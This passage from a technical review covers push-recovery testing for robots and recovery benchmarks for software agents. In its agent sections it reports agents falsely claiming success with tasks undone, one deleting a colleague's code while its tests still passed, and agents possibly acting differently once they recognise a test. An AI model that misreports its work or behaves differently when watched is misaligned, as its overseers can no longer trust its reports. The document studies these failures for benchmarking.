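Koolen extends the calculation to several steps. Let d₀ be the greatest distance between ankle and capture point from which the robot can stop without stepping, and d_N the greatest distance from which it can stop within N steps:

d₀ = r

d_N = (L − r + d_{N−1})e^(−T√(g/z)) + r

Here r is the distance from ankle to toe, L the longest possible step and T the shortest time a step can take. For the robot in the example, with steps of up to 60 cm, the limits for a forward push are:

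| Steps allowed | Furthest capture point | Largest push |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 cm | 24 N·s |
| One | 28 cm | 56 N·s |
| Two | 32 cm | 64 N·s |
| Any number | 34 cm | 67 N·s |

The first step more than doubles the survivable push, while further steps add little. Stepping faster would help much more. Halving the step time from 0.4 to 0.2 seconds would raise the final limit from 67 to 151 N·s.

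These limits leave out the hip response and the details of the robot's joints. *Stability Region Based Analysis of Walking and Push Recovery Control* (2021) includes the joints and motors. It maps the states from which a robot can keep its balance without moving its feet and those from which it can still take a step, but only for movement forwards and backwards.

Researchers can also measure by experiment how hard a push a robot can withstand. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes to Bolt, a small two-legged robot, from all directions, and maps the largest impulse it withstood from each direction, relative to its weight. Bolt generally coped better with pushes to its back and sides than to its front. Scaling by weight helps when comparing robots of different sizes, since a push of 4% of body weight for one second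 changes any robot's speed by about 0.4 m/s.

The largest push a robot survives tends to overstate how well it recovers, because this figure can only rise as the tester tries more pushes, and the robot may have fallen after smaller ones. Reporting which pushes it survives at a fixed rate is more informative. *LocoWM* (2026) maps the pushes that a walking robot handles at least half the time, and finds that the robot tolerates larger pushes from the side than from the front or back.

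### Measured impacts on a real biped

Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, pushed Digit, a humanoid robot, with a machine from crash and helmet testing instead of by hand. The machine used compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram into the front of the robot while it stepped in place. The ram's peak speed stayed within 0.1 m/s of the intended value.

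Researchers hit the same robot with a ram 36 times while testing three different controllers. For each controller, they raised the pressure gradually and stopped early if the robot failed twice in a row. With the best controller, the robot withstood a ram carrying 26.4 N·s of momentum, about the same as an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

Weng and colleagues argue that testers should specify the ram's momentum rather than its force. The force depends on how long the contact lasts, and a robot that gives way makes the contact longer and gentler. In their tests, the ram slowed at different rates depending on the robot's controller. The tester controls the ram's momentum before contact, but the robot doesn't receive exactly that amount. A 6.4 kg ram arriving at 4 m/s carries 25.6 N·s, but if it bounces back at 0.5 m/s, the robot has received 28.8 N·s.

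Digit sometimes recovered from a harder impact than one that had made it fall. With one controller, it fell at 3.89 m/s, recovered at 4.23 m/s and fell again at 4.26 m/s. With another, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The phase of the gait may explain some of this. Weng and colleagues recorded the phase but didn't fix it, because they thought it unfair to test every controller at one chosen phase. With only 9 to 14 impacts per controller, they couldn't estimate a recovery rate for each phase and impact speed.

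Even deciding whether Digit had fallen took some judgement, because the robot was loosely attached to an overhead rail for protection and never hit the ground. The researchers watched it and then checked its recorded motion to decide whether it had failed.

### From balance models to random pushes in training

Many earlier controllers calculated their response from a balance model while the robot was moving. In *Capture Steps*, Missura, Bennewitz and Behnke (2020) fitted a linear inverted pendulum to the robot's measured motion and used it to calculate when and where the robot should step after a push. *A Model Predictive Capture Point Control Framework for Robust Humanoid Balancing* (2023) combines ankle, hip and stepping responses in one controller.

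With reinforcement learning, most of this work happens during training. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, so researchers can push it at random and reward it for continuing its task. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists random disturbances among the ways to prepare a policy for the differences between simulation and a real robot. The researchers also varied the simulated robot's mass and joint positions. Their policy then controlled ANYmal, a real four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, which kept following joystick commands while people pushed its body. The paper doesn't report how hard the pushes were.

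A separate policy, trained to get up after a fall, turned ANYmal upright from all nine positions tested, including one that was almost upside down. The test is the legged equivalent of a benchmark that starts from a failed scene, and it shows that a fall doesn't have to end the run.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, applied external forces during training in a two-stage method. A "teacher" policy in simulation received the true shape of the ground and the size of the forces acting on it. A "student" policy received only a history of readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, so it had to respond to a push based on its effects on the body. The student learned, using DAgger, to copy the teacher in situations that the student itself got into. One simulated test applied a sideways force for five seconds, in 100 trials.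 On real robots, the policy completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a failure, which is impressive evidence of robustness but does not measure push recovery.

The balance models are still useful alongside learning. *Data-Efficient and Safe Learning for Humanoid Locomotion* (2019) combined a learned policy with a balance model and trained it under random simulated forces of up to 600 N. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) built balance principles into the reward. As the pushes grew, the simulated robot went from ankle and hip movements to stepping, and at 300 N or more it also braced itself with its hands. With the same policy, the robot stood up from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying on its back in 93.4% of 10,000 trials.

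### Recent humanoid results

Three simulation studies from 2026 report survival rates for pushes of known size. *RecoverFormer* pushed the torso of a 35 kg Unitree G1 for 0.1 seconds, from eight directions. *ADP* pushed a robot of about 33 kg from four directions. *iGPC* pushed a humanoid twice near a rail, and compared a policy that could grab the rail with one that used only the robot's legs.

| Study | Push | Change in speed | Recovered or stayed up |
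|---|---|---|---|
| *RecoverFormer* | 10 N·s | 0.3 m/s | 100% |
| *RecoverFormer* | 25–30 N·s | 0.7–0.9 m/s | Over 68% |
| *ADP* | 99 N·s | 3.0 m/s | 91% |
| *iGPC*, legs only | Not given | 2.0–2.5 m/s | 82% |
| *iGPC*, legs only | Not given | 2.5–3.0 m/s | 60% |
| *iGPC*, with rail | Not given | 2.0–2.5 m/s | 95% |
| *iGPC*, with rail | Not given | 2.5–3.0 m/s | 83% |

*ADP* also gives the largest push at which the success rate stays above 80%, which was 115.5 N·s.

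The *ADP* policy recovered more often than *RecoverFormer*, although it was tested with a push more than three times as large on a robot of similar weight. *ADP* may be the better policy, but its test may also have been easier despite the larger push. A push to the torso tends to tip the robot as well as move it, and a simulator that only changes the speed of the whole body leaves out that rotation.

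The studies can also differ in what they count as a fall. In *RecoverFormer*, the robot fails if it tilts more than 45 degrees or isn't standing steadily within 10 seconds. In *iGPC*, it counts as having fallen only if its knee, pelvis, torso or head presses on the ground with more than 10 N for three control steps in a row. A robot that tilts 50 degrees and then catches itself fails the first test and passes the second. Such differences remain even when results are given in a common unit, though they are easier to spot.

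Measurements on real humanoids are much rougher. *Booster Lab* (2026) reports recoveries after a 10 kg ball, released from 1.3 m, hit the robot, and estimates the impulse at up to about 50 N·s. The ball would gain about that much momentum from the drop, so the estimate is right if the ball stops completely on impact. The study shows the recoveries in pictures and gives no survival rate.

*Reactive Humanoid Multi-Contact Using Learned Stability Models* (2026) compared a new method of planning a real robot's response to pushes with another method, alternating between the two. The researchers couldn't measure the pushes directly, so they used the capture point to check that they were similar. The speed at which the capture point moved away from its intended position at the moment of the push differed by less than 5% between the two sets of pushes. The new planner cut the average recovery time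 by 57%. Testers who push by hand could use the same check on any robot that records its own motion well enough.

### Test rigs and rules

The EU project EUROBENCH set out to give laboratories common ways of measuring robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, its plan included one test facility for humanoids and another for wearable robots. In *COMTEST Project*, Lippi, Mergner and colleagues (2021) describe a EUROBENCH-funded test stand for posture control. They argue that hitting a robot with a swinging weight shows whether it can balance in some situations but doesn't give a repeatable measurement.

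Some of the EUROBENCH work concerned people wearing exoskeletons. According to Exoskeleton Report (2022), researchers at a 2022 meeting presented a balance test that uses a handheld pushing device. The University of Twente describes a system called BenchBalance that records the strength, direction and location of each push and relates them to the wearer's recovery time. This is a useful compromise because a person still applies the push but sensors measure it.

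A single short push tests only one kind of disturbance. The Natural Machine Motion Initiative's *A Method to Benchmark the Resilience of Robot Balance* describes five protocols, including sudden impacts, forces that rise and fall in a regular wave, and forces that build up slowly. A robot that survives an impact by stepping might do badly against a steady push.

The RoboCup Humanoid League, a robot soccer competition, includes a push-recovery challenge for its largest class of robots (*RC HL 2024 Rules*, 2024). In *RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo*, Pavlichenko, Ficht and colleagues report that the University of Bonn's team NimbRo won that class's technical challenges in 2022 with a system that included capture steps. EUROBENCH also invited RoboCup teams to contribute their push-recovery data so that the teams could compare their robots with others.

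Formal standards are less advanced. In June 2023, the standards body ASTM began work on *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), with Weng as the technical contact. He told ASTM (2023) that the aim is to measure whether a robot can walk without falling over, and so whether it is safe enough to work near people. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed the test as a proposal and had no active standards.

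The international standard ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still (IEEE, 2025). In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard at stage 30.20, which means that consultation on the committee draft had begun. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard could be ready in mid-2028. ISO's public summary excludes robots used around the general public and doesn't mention a minimum push that a robot must survive.

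### What manipulation lacks

Dividing a push's impulse by the robot's mass gives the change in speed, and the capture point converts that into a distance that can be compared with the length of the foot. Manipulation has no similar calculation for most disturbances. For example, how far an object was moved is a poor measure of how hard it is for the robot to recover.

A limited version for grasping could divide the object's shift by the gripper's clearance on each side of it. With 1.5 cm of clearance, a 3 cm shift across the gripper is twice the clearance, and the robot will miss unless it corrects its course. Reporting shifts this way would make tests with different grippers easier to compare, but it wouldn't work for disturbances such as turning a cup upside down or removing a gear from a finished assembly.

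Manipulation also lacks a model that predicts which disturbed states are recoverable, so RoboRecover had to find out by running policies from each failed scene. For a push, two measurements and the robot's stepping limits give a rough prediction of whether the robot can recover. This prediction covers only what the robot's body can do, and a robot with a flawed policy may still fall after a push it could have survived. Testers can therefore treat a fall well inside the limit as a sign of a weakness in the policy.

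### What push tests leave out

Push tests nearly always require the robot to stay upright and perhaps return to its commanded speed. A robot can pass even if it drops a tray of cups while regaining its balance. *LocoWM* counts a push as a success only if the robot also keeps its payload.

After a push, the robot's next subgoal is to regain its balance, whatever it was doing before. If someone instead undoes a finished step of a task, the robot has to decide which step to return to, and a capture point can't help with that choice.

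The US standards agency NIST is developing a benchmark for humanoids that includes handling objects in confined spaces, understanding a scene and making decisions. A tester could combine the two kinds of test by pushing a humanoid while it carries a cup to a saucer. The tester would then report the size of the push in newton-seconds, whether the robot stayed up, and whether the cup reached the saucer.

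## What carries over to software agents

A software agent is a program in which a language model issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can edit code, fill in web forms or make payments. Some researchers now let the same kind of agent operate a robot, which provides early evidence of how it responds when something undoes its physical progress.

### Language-model agents that operate robots

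In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot without any robot-specific training. For each task, the model received an annotated description of one demonstration, then used camera images to choose target positions for the grippers. In one run, the robot put a teacup on its saucer, then knocked it off while handling the teapot. The agent detected this and put the cup back before continuing.

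The researchers show two trained policies, π0.5 and the world-action model OpenWAM-α, failing to place the cup on the saucer in the same task. Neither policy therefore had to recover from a completed step being undone. The agent itself had caused the disturbance in its run, and the objects and camera views differed between the runs. The agent's result comes from one selected run, so it shows that the agent can return to a finished step but not how often it does.

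The overall scores come from 510 runs across 26 tasks:

| Controller | All tasks | Teacup and teapot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 46.7% | 85% |
| π0.5 alone | 41.4% | 30% |
| OpenWAM-α alone | 55.3% | 45% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra, able to call on π0.5 | 53.0% | 30% |

Access to π0.5 improved the agent's performance overall but made it much worse on the teacup task. In one teacup run, the agent placed the cup, checked it, and then called π0.5 to grasp the teapot. The robot's hand tipped the saucer, and the cup landed upside down on the table. π0.5 receives the same instruction every time and no record of the finished steps, so it had no instruction to protect the cup.

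The agent's own checks were also unreliable. It received new images only after each movement ended, typically after 1.6 seconds. In 21 failed runs, it stopped early and claimed success with part of the task undone. In seven of those runs, the dishwasher door was still open.

In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026) studied robot-use agents, which write short programs from a library of robot skills. After three rounds of improving the library, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in only 15% of runs on one group of multi-step kitchen tasks. One of the four main reasons they give for persistent failures is that later actions can undo completed subgoals.

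A supervising program can misjudge progress too. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model watches an unchanged VLA and steps in when progress stalls. With GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, the success rate of the VLA Xiaomi-Robotics-1 rose from 57.5% to 70.5% on 200 simulated kitchen scenes. But in a task that involved putting a loaf of bread into a basket, an earlier version kept recording progress because the robot was holding the loaf, even after the basket had gone out of view. It reported a problem only once the loaf lay on a bare counter. In another task, it told the robot to close the cabinet doors while a mug was still off its tray.

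The researchers then changed the rule so that holding an object no longer counts as progress towards placing it. The final version may still have made a similar mistake when it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

### Starting different agents from the same broken state

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database layout and stops after converting only some of the tables. A tester can create the software version of a benchmark that starts from a failed scene by copying the whole system, giving each agent an identical copy and asking it to finish the job.

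*Recovery-Bench*, from the AI company Letta, tests recovery in software agents by starting them from the environments and action histories of failed runs on command-line tasks. GPT-5 did relatively poorly from a clean start but much better in the recovery tests. RoboRecover found a similar reversal among robot policies, so in both fields rankings from clean starts can be a poor guide to recovery.

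A policy in RoboRecover takes over with a fresh history, while an agent in Recovery-Bench receives the record of the failed attempt along with the damaged environment. Letta (2025) attributes the difficulty to both the environment and the errors in the record. Running every agent with and without the record would show how much each contributes.

### Pairing each disturbed run with a clean one

An agent is fixing a bug when a colleague changes a function that the fix depends on. If the agent then fails, the change may have caused the failure, or the agent might have failed anyway. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by saving the agent's history and files partway through the task and restoring them twice. One copy continues without the change and the other with it. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change.

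Two other studies also pair runs, but they start each run from the beginning. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sets 519 tasks on working copies of websites and alters the site in one run of each pair. Some alterations, such as a phishing email already in the inbox, are initial-condition shifts, while others, such as a server error, happen during the task. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lets an action such as a payment go through and then drops the confirmation.

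| Test | Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Clean successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Shift | GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 25% | 30% |
| SWE-Shift | Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 18% | 26% |
| Altered websites | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 45% | 58% |
| UndoBench | Two small Llama models | 84% | 39% | 47% |

The last column follows individual cases. All 17 systems in SWE-Shift did worse after the change. People's success rate fell less than agents' did on the website tasks. It dropped by 10 points on the first attempt at 140 of the tasks, compared with an average of 23 points for six agents on the full set.

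Chance could explain some of the lost successes, because a language model may act differently each time. The same is true of robots. When Shen and colleagues ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1 again and merely repeated its original instruction at intervals, it succeeded in only 96 of the 115 scenes it had solved before. But chance can't explain a drop as large as that of GPT-6 Astra, which kept only 30% of its successes when disturbed. It succeeded in 67% of clean continuations, and the states in which it succeeded once will tend to be the easier ones, so a second clean attempt from those states should succeed at least 67% of the time on average.

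The scoring explains another part of the drop. After a change, SWE-Shift can also require the agent to preserve a colleague's work or to consult up-to-date information. In one case, the agent's code passed the original tests but the run failed, partly because the agent hadn't rechecked its source after editing. No system had a paired success in the scenarios with outdated evidence. Most robot tests would check only the final scene, so SWE-Shift's scores on disturbed runs are lower than they would be under that rule.

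### Silently undoing a finished step

To try the saucer test on a coding agent, a tester could wait until the agent has corrected a settings file, tested it and opened the next file. The tester would then restore the uncorrected version of the settings file without notifying the agent. The agent passes if both files are correct at the end.

None of the three paired studies reports this as a separate test. The closest is a group of website tasks in which the page shows a change as saved, but the server hasn't stored it. The step was never completed rather than undone, but the agent is in much the same position because it has good reason to believe the step is finished. The six agents failed 70% of these runs. In three-quarters of their failures across all the altered websites, the agent declared the run finished while a required change was missing.

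π0.5 often behaved in a similar way when someone reversed a task it had nearly finished. That makes it plausible that coding agents would overlook a restored file, but this is an inference from robots and websites. Coding agents often rerun their tests before stopping, and a test that covers the settings file would expose the change.

The tester has to record when the agent last looked at the settings file. The agent may notice a change made before its final round of tests, but it will discover a later one only if it makes an extra check. The scoring must also examine the file directly, because tests can pass even when the agent has undone someone else's work. In one SWE-Shift case, an agent removed a colleague's new code while fixing a bug, and all 39 original tests still passed.

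This test could isolate detection better than its robot equivalent, because an agent that notices its file has been restored can usually repeat the edit. A robot may notice that a cup is missing and still drop it on the second attempt.

### An agent's own failures and other agents' failures

If three coding agents each fail to repair the same set of programs, a tester can save every failed attempt and have all three agents continue from each one. The tester can then see whether an agent is worse at recovering from its own failed attempts than from other agents', as robot policies were in RoboRecover.

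Software studies have tried parts of this, but a full comparison of recovery from an agent's own failures and from other agents' failures still seems to be missing. Recovery-Bench gives agents failed attempts to recover from, but it mainly compares recovery with a fresh start. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model takes over another's code and history at a preset point in the run, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

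Selection may account for much of the gap in the robot results. Software testers can look for a second cause by keeping the files fixed and changing the agent's history. If an agent does badly when continuing from its own failed attempt but much better once the tester removes the written record of that attempt, its earlier reasoning was probably hurting its performance. If removing the record makes no difference, the agent more likely finds the problem hard.

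### Where the analogy fails

A robot can't undo a spill, but a tester or a software agent can often restore files and databases exactly. They can't do the same for actions that reach the outside world. A second email can correct the first but can't unsend it, and a refund doesn't erase the original payment.

This makes retrying more dangerous than it usually is for a robot, which can often sensibly close its gripper again after a missed grasp. In UndoBench, an agent that retried after losing a confirmation caused a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53% of trials. One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise a repeat. For subscription renewals, this raised recovery from 40% to 100%. But only three of the 12 test workflows used services that recognised the key. Three more prevented duplicates in other ways, such as a database rule that blocks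 a repeated change. The other six had no protection, so duplicates still occurred in 45% of all trials. A software test should therefore count what the agent did to the outside world as well as whether it finished the task.

A software agent also sees a change only if it checks. A robot policy receives a new image with every prediction, so a moved cup will normally appear in its input eventually. A coding agent receives only the output of the commands it chooses to run, so it can't notice that a file has been restored until it opens or tests that file. An agent that fails may never have looked, or may have looked and then done the wrong thing, and testers should count these failures separately.

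Even an agent that checks the current state may have a history that contradicts it, such as the old contents of a file and a note that the tests passed. Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the weaker systems by announcing the change, then also showing them the current state, and finally also removing the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation gave the largest gain in four of the five. All three steps together added 6 to 9 points, but paired success reached only 11% to 18%. OpenVLA had a similar problem on LIBERO-Recovery, where it usually failed even when told which subgoals were complete.

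Finally, a language-model agent may recognise the disturbance as a test. A file that changes back for no apparent reason is suspicious, and an agent that suspects a test might check its work more carefully. These studies don't measure how often that happens. Testers can reduce the risk by using changes that occur in ordinary work, such as a colleague merging an old version of a file. They can also report runs separately when the agent's written reasoning mentions a test.

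### Which robot findings apply to software

The test designs carry over to software agents more safely than the results. A robot's recovery rate can't be used to predict a coding agent's, because robot recovery depends heavily on physical skill. Shen and colleagues estimate that 53% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures were physical, such as a pitcher tipping over after the robot let go. Another 24% involved the wrong target, and 19% involved losing track of the order or progress of the task. Software agents can make the last two kinds of mistake, but not the physical ones.

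Extra time may also help robots and software agents differently. A robot that keeps repeating a grasp can eventually succeed by luck. In SWE-Shift, raising the token limit from 1 million to 4 million (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes) helped somewhat, but raising it from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points. This is probably because an agent that doesn't know its information is out of date has no reason to use the extra time to check it.

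Software changes also have no unit of size like the newton-seconds used to measure a push. Counting the edits doesn't work, because one changed character can break a program and a thousand changed lines of comments may have no effect. Huang and colleagues instead check the effect of each change before using it. An agent that ignores the change must fail, and at least one valid way to finish the task must remain. A tester can apply these conditions to a restored file as easily as to a fallen cup, and they are close to the ones Liu and colleagues set for a recoverable robot failure.
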